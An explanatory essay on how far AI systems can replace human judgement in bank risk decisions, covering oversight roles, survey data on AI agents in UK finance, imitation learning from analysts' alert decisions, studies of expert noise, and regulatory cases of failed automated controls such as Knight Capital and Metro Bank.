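# Whether AI can replace human judgement in bank risk management, and when people must stay in the loop

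## Which risk decisions banks make, and how far machines already make them

Bank risk management means deciding which risks a bank takes, how large they may grow and which it must report. The main kinds are credit risk (a borrower does not repay), market risk (prices move against the bank's holdings) and operational risk (fraud, failed systems and human error). Banks must also by law look for money laundering among their customers. All of this work consists of risk decisions, which are individual choices to accept, refuse, limit or report a risk.

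Software has made some of these choices for decades, since lenders began to approve loans by statistical score. Developers now also fit machine-learning models to past cases instead of writing every rule by hand. Generative AI can read a company's accounts and draft a memo about them. The newest systems are AI agents, which use tools to plan and carry out several steps with limited supervision. How much human judgement these systems can replace, and where a person has to stay involved, depends a good deal on the decision.

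### Five decisions

A card payment takes a second or two from tap to approval. In that time the bank's software gives the payment a fraud score, checks it against a set of rules, and approves or blocks it. That is too fast for a person to take part. Fraud analysts choose the rules beforehand and take calls afterwards from customers whose payments were blocked.

For a small consumer loan, the lender uses a scorecard, a formula that estimates the chance of default from facts such as income, debts and missed payments. The software approves applications if that chance is below one cut-off and refuses them if it is above a second, higher one. An underwriter assesses the cases in between by hand.

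Anti-money-laundering work starts when monitoring software raises an alert that a transaction or customer may be criminal. An analyst looks at the account and either closes the alert or escalates it to a senior investigator, who may file a report with the national authority.

Corporate loans take longer to decide. A relationship manager brings in the client, and a credit analyst writes a memo on the company's accounts, managers and market. A credit officer, or a committee for larger loans, then approves the loan, refuses it or asks for better terms.

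Banks set limits on the risk a trading desk may carry, for instance on the amount it would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point. Software checks the desk's positions against these limits. When the desk exceeds a limit, its head either cuts the position or asks a risk manager to allow the breach temporarily.

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for a large bank. Actual volumes depend on its size and business.

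| Decision | How often | When a wrong "yes" shows | When a wrong "no" shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Millions a day | Days to months, when the cardholder disputes the charge | Minutes to hours, when the customer complains |
| Small consumer loan | Hundreds or thousands a day | Months to about two years, as payments stop | Almost never |
| Money-laundering alert ("yes" = close it) | Thousands a month or more | Years later, through the police or a supervisor, or never | Days to weeks, if the investigator finds nothing |
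| Corporate loan | A few to some dozens a week | Often years | Rarely, if the company thrives with another lender |
| Breach of a trading limit | A few a week, many more in a market panic | Hours to weeks, if the position loses money | Same period, since the bank can work out what the position would have earned |

Even quick feedback can mislead. Allowing a breach may have been a bad decision when the desk made money only by luck. The alert analyst makes far more decisions than the credit committee but hears about almost none of those that go wrong.

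### Three lines of defence

Banks divide the work of controlling risk among three groups, called lines of defence. The first line is the business, such as the relationship manager who wants to make a loan or the desk that wants to make a trade. It takes the risk and is responsible for it. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which set limits, challenge the first line's proposals and can refuse them. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two do what they claim to do and reports to the board. The arrangement is meant to ensure that the person who allows a trader to breach a limit earns nothing from the trade.

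Automation can unintentionally weaken the separation between lines of defence. If an AI agent drafts the credit memo and the credit officer uses the same underlying model to check it, both lines are prone to missing the same problems.

The second line also runs model risk management, the bank's procedures for testing, approving, monitoring and retiring its models. Specialists who did not build the model examine its data and method, compare its predictions with outcomes on cases its developers held back, and approve it for a stated use. They then watch for drift, a change over time in the data or the world that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, a scorecard fitted to data from years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers after rates rise.

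Generative AI and agents fit these procedures badly. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms, at three roundtables in late 2025, thought traditional validation was unsustainable in its current form as such systems spread. Validators have traditionally tried to understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, and participants no longer considered this tenable for the most complex systems. They also said second-line functions were cautious enough to delay deployment, but disagreed about whether this was good. Banks also disagree about who should be responsible for AI risk. *Banks split over AI risk management*, in the trade journal Risk.net, describes some banks that leave AI to specialist model teams and others that want senior leadership to oversee it as a risk to the whole enterprise.

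### The audit trail

A bank keeps an audit trail for each decision, recording the inputs, the choice, the reason, who decided and when. Here is an invented record for one money-laundering alert.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Alert 48213, raised 3 March 2026, 02:14 |
| Trigger | Five cash deposits in eight days, £9,400 in total |
| Inputs seen | Twelve months of transactions; customer profile (café owner, client since 2019); no earlier reports |
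| Choice | Close |
| Reason | Deposits in line with café takings; same pattern last spring |
| Decided by | Analyst 0317, first review |
| Time of decision | 4 March 2026, 10:42 |

Banks keep such records so that a reviewer, an auditor or a supervisor can later reconstruct what happened. Developers can also use them as training examples, because each record pairs the inputs to a decision with the choice a person made, and a large bank has a great many of them. Training a system to repeat those choices is called imitation learning.

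The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, recommended in June 2026 that firms keep an audit trail of every transaction an AI agent makes, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The FSB also wants explanations to cover the agent's intermediate steps, because an agent can take hundreds of them and go wrong at any one.

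### In, on and over the loop

A person can have one of three roles in an automated decision. A human in the loop approves or makes each decision before it takes effect, as the credit committee does. A human on the loop watches the system decide and can step in. Fraud staff do this when they monitor blocked cards and switch off a rule that has started blocking half the customers of one supermarket. A human over the loop sets the aims and limits and reviews results in aggregate. For example, the managers who set a scorecard's cut-offs and read the monthly default figures may never see an application. Banks call it an override when a person replaces the system's decision with a different one.

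The labels depend on which decision one counts. The Asian Banker describes a large international bank, one of the FSB's cases, whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts review and approve every rule before it goes live. A human is therefore in the loop for the rules, but not for the payments they block. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. By the same account, it helped the bank cut its fraud losses by more than a fifth between the first half of financial year 2025 and the same months of 2026. That is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

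For agents in general, the FSB leans towards "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set the boundaries of what an agent may do and leave individual decisions to it. This is close to having a human over the loop, and the FSB's reason for it is scale. For agents that move money, especially customers' money, the FSB also wants human approval or two separate authorisations above a threshold value.

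### How far automation has gone

The best series of figures comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed financial firms four times since 2019. In the third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

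The survey counted uses rather than decisions, so it does not show how many decisions machines make alone. A fraud model that scores every card payment in the country counts as one use, and so does a tool that sorts job applications. Nobody has published the share of risk decisions that software makes without a person, but for card payments and small loans it must be far above 2%.

The fourth survey appeared on 26 October 2026, with questions about agents. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 196 firms took part and 105 of them answered the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. The firms could report several kinds:

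| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The second row matters at least as much as the last row, which press coverage focused on. Nearly half of these firms already have agents that act within fixed rules, but most of the agents write code or help with office work. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

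The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, while the 2% figure for 2024 is a share of uses, so their match is a coincidence and doesn't show that nothing changed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the rise in AI use from 75% of firms to 86% also needs careful interpretation, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Both surveys also rely on self-reporting by firms.

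Other counts are very different. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The gap probably comes from how "autonomy" is defined. An agent that may act only within fixed rules has some autonomy, and under a loose enough definition nearly every agent in the British survey would count as autonomous.

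What firms and their advisers say about particular decisions fits the British picture better. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This presumably concerns newer systems, since rule-based algorithms have executed orders for years. In lending, banks now use AI for paperwork. According to The Asian Banker, the Singaporean bank DBS has begun to build controls for AI agents used in preparing credit memos. Accounting advisers told Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, that banks use AI to refresh credit scores and update the value of collateral, but people still decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. The obstacle they named is that a bank has to show an auditor how it reached that figure.

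In alert handling and other compliance work, software increasingly does the first analysis. Vall Herard, who runs the compliance-software firm Saifr, told FinTech Global in *AI is moving closer to the risk decision* that some firms have started to delegate low-risk decisions to AI but not high-risk ones. Because he sells such software and has an interest in its wider use, his statement about high-risk decisions carries more weight than the one about low-risk decisions.

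Firms have gone further in adopting AI than in supervising it after launch. According to DIGIT, 94% of fully responding firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews. For the most important systems bought from outside, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms, according to Legal 500. A person on the loop at a bank in that position may have little information with which to supervise the system.

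### The dispute

Banks disagreed about human oversight of AI models before AI agents arrived. Risk.net reported on the debate at its Risk USA conference in *Banks split on human oversight of AI models*. The article dates from 2023 at the latest, because it mentions Pacific Western, which merged into Banc of California at the end of that year. Most firms at the time supervised their machine-learning models. Stephen Hsu, Pacific Western's head of model risk management, did not want an unsupervised model to make automated decisions, and he expected that regulators wouldn't either. Another expert thought the models could be trusted to decide.

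Hsu's point about regulators is weaker now. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of generative AI and agents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers by factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system may do alone. The top tier includes fully autonomous systems with a high impact on customers or finances. The OCC suggests closer control of these systems but does not forbid them. Uses that may draw examiners' attention include payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud.

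Since an outright ban has been ruled out, the debate is about how well the machine can decide and whether people can still tell when it is wrong. Some people argue for trusting the machine because a bank has years of recorded decisions by its own experienced staff, with the inputs and the choice for each. They expect a system that learns from enough of these records to choose as the staff would, but faster and without tiring. Opponents accept that the system may match the staff on ordinary days. But they argue that somebody must still be able to tell when it has gone wrong, and that a record of past choices, however long, does not provide that ability.

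## The case that a system trained on past decisions can make them

In 1965, Ward and Davis suggested giving a computer the facts about a group of people and the assignments an institution had made for them. The computer would work out how much each fact had counted and assign newcomers in the same way. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who expected such a computer to be more consistent than people with the same information, and therefore somewhat more accurate. The case for automating a bank's alert handling today relies on much the same reasoning, with far more data and better models.

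### From the audit trail to a working system

The argument fits money-laundering alerts best, because a large bank accumulates a few hundred thousand of them over several years. Developers collect these records and remove anything the analyst could not have known at the time, such as a note an investigator added a month later. They train a model on the older cases to predict the analyst's decision, then test it on the newest ones.

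Write x for the inputs to an alert and a for the analyst's choice. A model with adjustable parameters θ turns x into a probability p for each possible choice. Imitation learning looks for the θ that makes the following sum, taken over all recorded alerts i, as large as possible:

Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Training maximises the probability of the choices that the analysts recorded. In the café owner's case described earlier, the analyst closed the alert. If the model gives "close" a probability of 0.8 for that alert, the case adds log 0.8, or about −0.22, to the sum. A probability of 0.1 would add −2.30, so training moves the parameters away from values that make the recorded choice unlikely. The sum has no term for whether the café owner was laundering money.

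Much of the case for imitating past decisions is that a system can follow the majority of analysts, even when the analyst on shift would have disagreed with them. If eight out of ten analysts would close a certain kind of alert and two would escalate it, the best possible model gives "close" a probability of 0.8. A system that always takes the more likely choice will then close every alert of that kind.

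Developers can also adapt a language model, which can read the free text in a customer's file. The objective stays the same, but the choice is now a string of words, so the model learns to write the reason as well as the verdict. That reason is a prediction of what an analyst would have written, and it may have little to do with how the model reached the verdict. As a check, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, require their system to cite evidence for its claims and list separately what supports the recommendation, what contradicts it and what is missing. They then change a fact in the file and test whether the recommendation and the reason both change sensibly. For instance, if the system recommended closing the alert because the deposits match café takings, it should no longer do so when the café owner is changed to a student with no business.

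Developers next count how often the model and the analysts agree on the held-back cases. If the result is good, the bank runs the system in shadow mode, where it gives a verdict on every live alert that has no effect and that the analysts don't see. This catches mistakes that a test on old records can miss, such as a data field that is always present in the archive but arrives two days late in practice. It also produces new disagreements between the system and the analysts. Agreement measures only how closely the system matches the analysts, so to find out whose verdicts are right, a senior investigator can review these disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the system.

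The system then takes over the alerts on which it is most confident. A bank might let it close any alert for which it gives "close" a probability above 99%, and leave the others to analysts. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong closure would do. Whenever an analyst overrides a recommendation, the bank adds the case to the training data.

Overrides are especially useful when the system is an agent that carries out a whole investigation. An agent that departs from what an analyst would do on 1% of its steps has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. It may then be in a situation that the archive hardly covers, because no analyst got into it, and overrides supply the missing examples.

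Once the system closes most alerts by itself, analysts no longer judge them, so the bank has to keep sending a random sample to people or the model will end up learning from its own output. Each retraining can also make the model worse at something it used to do well. James Mackonochie of the regulatory-software firm CUBE told FinTech Global that the leading teams write their test cases before an agent has any contact with customers and rerun them after every change.

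### Reading an agreement figure

If the shadow test shows that the system and the analysts agree on 90% of alerts, chance could account for most of that agreement, because analysts close most alerts anyway. If the system and the analysts each close 90% of alerts, chosen independently at random, both will close 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the alerts and both will escalate 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance.

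Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A program that closed every alert without reading it would also agree with these analysts 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

The same figures for 1,000 alerts look like this:

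| | System closes | System escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst closes | 850 | 50 |
| Analyst escalates | 50 | 50 |

The analysts escalated 100 alerts, and the system closed half of them. A manager who reads only "90% agreement" would not guess that.

Whether 0.44 is a bad result depends on how well the analysts agree with each other. If two analysts separately reviewing the same alerts also reach a kappa of 0.44, the system's decisions match an analyst's about as closely as another analyst's do.

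Disagreement between analysts also limits how often any system can agree with them. Suppose most analysts would give the same verdict on any given alert, and each analyst departs from that verdict at random on 5% of alerts. Two analysts will then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of alerts. A system that always returned the majority verdict would agree with any one analyst on only 95%. A vendor who reports 98% agreement in such a bank has probably included an input that reveals the answer, such as the analyst's identity or a field that someone fills in after the decision.

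Under the same assumptions, a system with 90% agreement differs from the majority verdict on 5% to 6% of alerts, only slightly more often than an analyst does. The calculation assumes that the system's errors are scattered. If they all concern one type of customer, the total will be the same but the consequences may be much worse.

### How much experts disagree

Banks could measure how far their analysts agree, but firms seldom try. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) found that neither of two financial firms they worked with had ever considered whether its staff's judgements were consistent. Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, used "noise" to mean chance variation between judgements that should be the same, as distinct from bias, which is error in one direction.

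To measure noise, managers at the two firms wrote several realistic case files. Staff spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them, without knowing that the study was about consistency. For each pair of people, the researchers divided the difference between their two values by the average of the two, so values of $600 and $1,000 would differ by 50%. Executives expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average difference was 48% at one firm, where about 70 professionals took part, and 60% at the other, where about 50 did. Staff with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as the rest.

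In the best-known audit, Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer in 2015, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, appears to describe the same audit and reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims. Kahneman gave the underwriters' figure as 50% in remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), and added that the underwriters were wasting their time as far as assessing risk went.

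These people were setting prices, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing whether to close or escalate an alert. The percentages therefore don't apply to alert analysts, but the same method can be used to test them. A noise audit doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it is one of the few tests of alert handling that a bank can finish in a day.

People also judge the same case differently at different times. Kahneman and his co-authors cite pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, with a correlation of only 0.61 between the two sets of ratings. An analyst who closes an alert on Monday might have escalated it on Friday, but the audit trail will show only the decision to close it.

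### Why a model of a person can beat the person

A formula fitted to many of a person's judgements can make better judgements than that person. Goldberg's explanation was that a person's judgement combines a policy, which may be quite good, with random error from boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction. The formula picks up the policy but drops most of the error, because random error does not depend on the inputs.

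Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' scores on 11 test scales. All the patients already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which he treated as the correct answer. He fitted a separate weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the person 72% of the time. The gain of 0.03 is small, but the formulas used no information that the psychologists lacked.

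Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better still, reaching 0.35, while a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A credit committee already pools its members' judgements, so a model of it might be cheaper but would have little noise to remove. Alert analysts mostly work alone. A model trained on all their verdicts together is closest to Goldberg's formula for the pooled group, which scored 0.33 against the typical psychologist's 0.28.

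### The lens model equation

Psychologists have an equation for when the copy will win. Goldberg used a version that Tucker published in 1964:

r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the recorded cues predicts the truth, and G is how closely the judge's own weighting of the cues matches that best one. Their product, G · Rₑ, can be read as the judge's valid use of the recorded cues. Rₛ measures the judge's consistency by how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's choices.

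If a judge's valid use of the recorded cues is 0.6, their consistency is 0.7, and the second term is zero, their accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model of the judge uses the same weights but applies them identically each time, which raises consistency to 1 and accuracy to 0.60.

The second term, which begins with C, is what the model loses: whatever the judge gets right that a weighted sum of the recorded cues does not. The most important part is valid knowledge from outside those cues, such as when an analyst may have phoned the branch and learned that the café has just opened a second shop. The term also includes valid ways of combining the recorded cues, such as treating cash deposits as suspicious only when the account is new. Modern models can learn those combinations, so what they lose is mainly knowledge that nobody recorded.

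If Rₑ is 0.75, the second term has to supply 0.18 to make up the difference, so the judge would need to know enough to have a C of about 0.38. Goldberg's psychologists had an average C of only 0.08.

Goldberg's result is weak evidence for decisions that depend on knowledge outside the data. The psychologists in the study judged only from test profiles and never met the patients, so they had no outside knowledge that a formula would miss. An analyst who works entirely from a screen is in a similar position, but a credit officer who has walked round the factory can also draw on what they saw there.

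### What the judges' own weights add

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in graduate admissions. His 1971 study compared the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students with the ratings that faculty gave those students in 1969, after some years in the programme. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's, while a model of the committee reached 0.25. However, only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that he could compare. With so few cases, 0.19 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gap between the two correlations is very weak evidence by itself.

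The pattern across five data sets reported by Dawes is more convincing. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had compared judges with models of those judges. They also tried weighted sums of the cues, some with random weights that kept each cue in the sensible direction and others with equal weights. The figures are correlations with the truth.

| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
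|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges in all five. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than models of the officers did. Goldberg reversed that result by rescaling the inputs.

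The columns on the right weaken the case for imitation. Random weights did about as well as weights learned from the judges, and equal weights did better every time. Most of the gain therefore came from applying sensible cues consistently, and hardly any from how the experts weighed them. A bank might get a good part of the benefit by adding up half a dozen obvious warning signs, without an archive of past decisions. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend rules of this type, with six to eight equally weighted variables. An imitation system should beat such a rule in testing before a bank pays for it.

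In every one of these studies, however, somebody had already reduced the case to a few numbers, each known to push the prediction up or down. Dawes insisted that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. An alert consists of a year of transactions, a customer profile and some free text, and most of the analyst's skill lies in spotting what matters. A model may well learn from a large archive of decisions which patterns analysts look for, while equal weights cannot help until somebody has identified the cues. But the studies from the 1970s didn't test whether a model can learn this, so they support the claim about consistency much better than the claim about expertise.

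Copying also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. In the 1971 paper, quoted in Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), Dawes wrote that a model improves on people who follow valid principles poorly, provided that their lapses are not systematically related to the facts they consider. Lapses caused by tiredness meet this condition. But if analysts share a habit of giving little scrutiny to customers who have been with the bank for decades, their lapses are related to a fact they consider, and a model would repeat that habit more consistently than they do.

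Where a bank knows how its decisions turned out, it should usually train the system on those outcomes. Banks have them for card fraud and for the consumer loans they approved. In Goldberg's study, a simple formula derived from the actual diagnoses reached 0.44, well above the typical model of a psychologist. Goldberg proposed modelling judges only where there were no usable outcome data. Among common bank decisions, money-laundering alerts fit that description best, because banks seldom learn which alerts they were wrong to close.

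### What banks run today

The argument from consistency depends on a weighted sum returning the same answer every time, which language models may not do. The consultancy McKinsey put the consistency of AI systems across repeated runs at between 72% and 100%, in an October 2026 report covered in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. At the low end, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. In the lens model's terms, such a system brings back some of the noise it was supposed to remove. Developers can reduce the variation by limiting the randomness in the model's word choice, or by running each case several times and taking the majority answer, which costs more.

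The largest claims about alert handling also come from McKinsey. Agents could cut the human effort in transaction-monitoring investigations by 30% to 50%, according to a second McKinsey report, which The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* covered on 28 October 2026. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so it has an interest in the figure. It also claimed to have seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, but that does not show whether the investigations reached the right conclusions. The agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against a checklist, but a complete report can still recommend closing the wrong alert.

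An earlier McKinsey article, *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools*, gave the same range of 30% to 50% for manual workloads in general. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* put the gain at 15% to 20% for tools that only assist investigators. If both figures are roughly right, much of the saving depends on letting the system run the investigation from start to finish.

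People still make the decisions in the arrangements that McKinsey describes. In its second report, Hans-Georg Beyer, chief credit risk officer at the German bank Commerzbank, says that all judgements remain with his team. Commerzbank also uses software from the firm Hawk in its money-laundering controls. PYMNTS's *Commerzbank Taps Hawk to Fight Money Laundering With AI* reports Hawk's claim that the software produces more accurate alerts and fewer false ones. The software affects which cases reach an analyst, but the analyst still decides them.

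The outsourcing company Genpact has gone further towards automating the analyst's own job. Its AI agents examine the customer's behaviour, transactions, profile and earlier alerts, then recommend a next step with a written rationale and an audit trail. The Australian financial group AMP is among the first users. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* reports Genpact's own projection that handling time will fall by up to 80% on suitable cases. An analyst still has to approve any regulated action. Genpact says the product draws on its experience of reviewing large volumes of alerts for banks. That could mean its staff wrote rules and instructions based on that experience, rather than that a model was trained on past verdicts.

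*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds, and includes analysts' verdicts. One model raises alerts, and a language model writes an explanation of each for the analyst. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, which the developers attribute to real cases that the rules had missed. Analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to sort and drew their attention to warning signs they would not normally monitor. This feedback, which the developers collected themselves, suggests that the system can contribute something beyond analysts' existing habits, although a system that only imitated past verdicts would not be expected to do so.

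None of these deployments follows the full procedure, in which a system learns from analysts' choices, matches them in shadow mode and then closes alerts unaided. CafeF's *McKinsey* reports a McKinsey finding that may partly explain this. AI did better on tasks that people can easily check against data than on questions such as whether a customer's behaviour makes sense or whether a damaging news story is about the right person. Those questions come up constantly in alert handling. The finding comes mainly from projects at European banks in 2025 and 2026, and a model trained on a bank's own decisions might do better than a general one.

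Abhishek Bali, who runs the compliance-technology firm ZIGRAM, told FinTech Global that almost all AI in this field still supports a person's decision. He said firms keep it that way because of regulators' expectations and good sense rather than any limit in the technology. In the same interview, though, he called explainability by far the biggest obstacle. He said the models' ability to give an auditable account of their reasoning has not advanced as fast as their other abilities.

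## The case that people must still be able to tell when something has gone wrong

The case for imitation addresses how well a system decides the alerts it receives, but not what can go wrong around those decisions. The opposing view is that noticing such faults is a different task from deciding alerts. An analyst can decide an alert from the file alone, but to notice that the process has broken, someone needs an idea of what should be coming in and going out, and of what is happening outside the bank.

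### Why a good decider can be a poor detector

Imitation learning maximises a sum that depends on how well the model predicts the analyst's choice from the inputs x. The sum has no term for p(x), which is how often each kind of alert turns up. If café owners' deposits stop reaching the system, its answers on every other alert stay the same.

A broken data feed can even make the system more confident. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 alerts concern customers whom the bank has reported before, and that analysts escalate 16 of those 40. If the feed that supplies earlier reports fails and every customer's record shows "none", the system will treat these customers as if they had a clean history and close nearly all of their alerts. The share of alerts it closes will rise by at most 1.6 percentage points, which a manager could easily mistake for normal variation. But an analyst who reported one of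 those customers last month will know at once that the feed is broken when she sees "none" in the customer's file.

Agreement figures don't help when a whole group of customers is missing. If a bank buys a smaller lender and forgets to connect its accounts to the monitoring software, those accounts produce no alerts and don't affect the agreement figure. The bank could report 95% agreement while monitoring only half its customers.

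A system that learns from the archive is also slow to follow changes in the rules. Suppose a bank has three years of records in which analysts closed every alert of a certain kind, and a new regulation then requires them to escalate every one. An analyst who reads about the regulation can start escalating the same morning. Three months later, developers retrain the model on the whole archive. Only 3 of its 39 months follow the new rule, so if alerts arrive at a steady rate, the best-fitting model gives "escalate" a probability of about 8%. Developers can delete the older records or add the date as an input, but only after somebody has told them about the regulation.

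Criminals respond to what the bank does. If a gang learns that the bank doesn't treat café takings as suspicious, it will open a café. The system will then close alerts about the gang with high confidence, because they look like the ones that analysts were right to close. The gang may well fool an analyst too, but an analyst can read in the news that police have raided three cafés on one street.

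Software can do much of this detection. One way to watch for drift is to fit a second model to p(x), the distribution of inputs, and have it raise a warning when the mix of cases changes. But such a monitor compares the present with the past, so if a fault has been there since the first day, the monitor has no fault-free period to compare with.

Small faults are also hard to see in a system's output. If monitoring software raises an average of 300 alerts a month and the alerts are independent events, the monthly count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √300, or about 17. Losing 6% of the bank's transactions would reduce the count by about 18, a drop that chance alone could easily cause. Comparing the number of transactions that leave one database with the number that arrive in the next would expose the loss the same day.

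But somebody has to think of comparing those two numbers. So the argument is that someone must understand the process well enough to know what should be true of it, and be able to check that against something other than the system's own output. That person doesn't have to spot every fault by eye.

### Five controls that failed

Regulators have described several automated controls that failed without anyone intervening in time. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, covers a stockbroker's runaway trading software. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank and its *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling Bank, an app-based bank, cover financial crime controls at two British banks. AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, brought a case against the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in 2017. Legal 500's *Record Penalty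 Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law-firm article, sets out the findings in the latest case, which led to a penalty for Bank of America in October 2026.

| Firm | Fault | How long | Warning, and who saw it | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Disused code on one server sent orders without stopping | About 45 minutes in August 2012 | 97 automatic emails to staff before the market opened; nobody acted on them | Over $460 million lost | SEC |
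| Metro Bank | Monitoring software rejected transactions on accounts that customers had used on their opening day | June 2016 to July 2019 | Junior staff raised the rejected records with senior staff in 2017 and 2018 | Over 60 million transactions unmonitored, including some lost to other data faults; £16.7 million fine | FCA |
| Starling Bank | Software compared customers with only 39 of 3,088 people under sanctions | July 2017 to early 2023 | The FCA pointed out the narrow screening in March 2021 | At least one sanctioned person opened an account; £29 million fine, partly for other breaches | FCA |
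| Commonwealth Bank | Bank did not report large cash deposits at its machines on time | About three years | AUSTRAC drew the bank's attention to most of the missing reports | 53,506 late reports; A$700 million penalty, partly for other breaches | AUSTRAC |
| Bank of America | Alert settings let suspicious activity pass without investigation | Years | The bank's own validation reports flagged the settings repeatedly | Over $5 billion of suspicious transactions reported late; $1.2 billion penalty | Legal 500 |

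Knight's trouble began when a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed the firm's stock orders. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched the old program on, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders with that flag started it again. The program should have stopped sending each order once it was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, without testing the program again. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions. Within 45 minutes Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

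Senior staff were watching as the market opened and saw positions pile up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, couldn't stop orders, and lagged on busy days. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too. The 97 emails had begun at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the opening, and their error message named the old program. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

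Comparing two numbers would probably have caught this fault and two of the others. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out.

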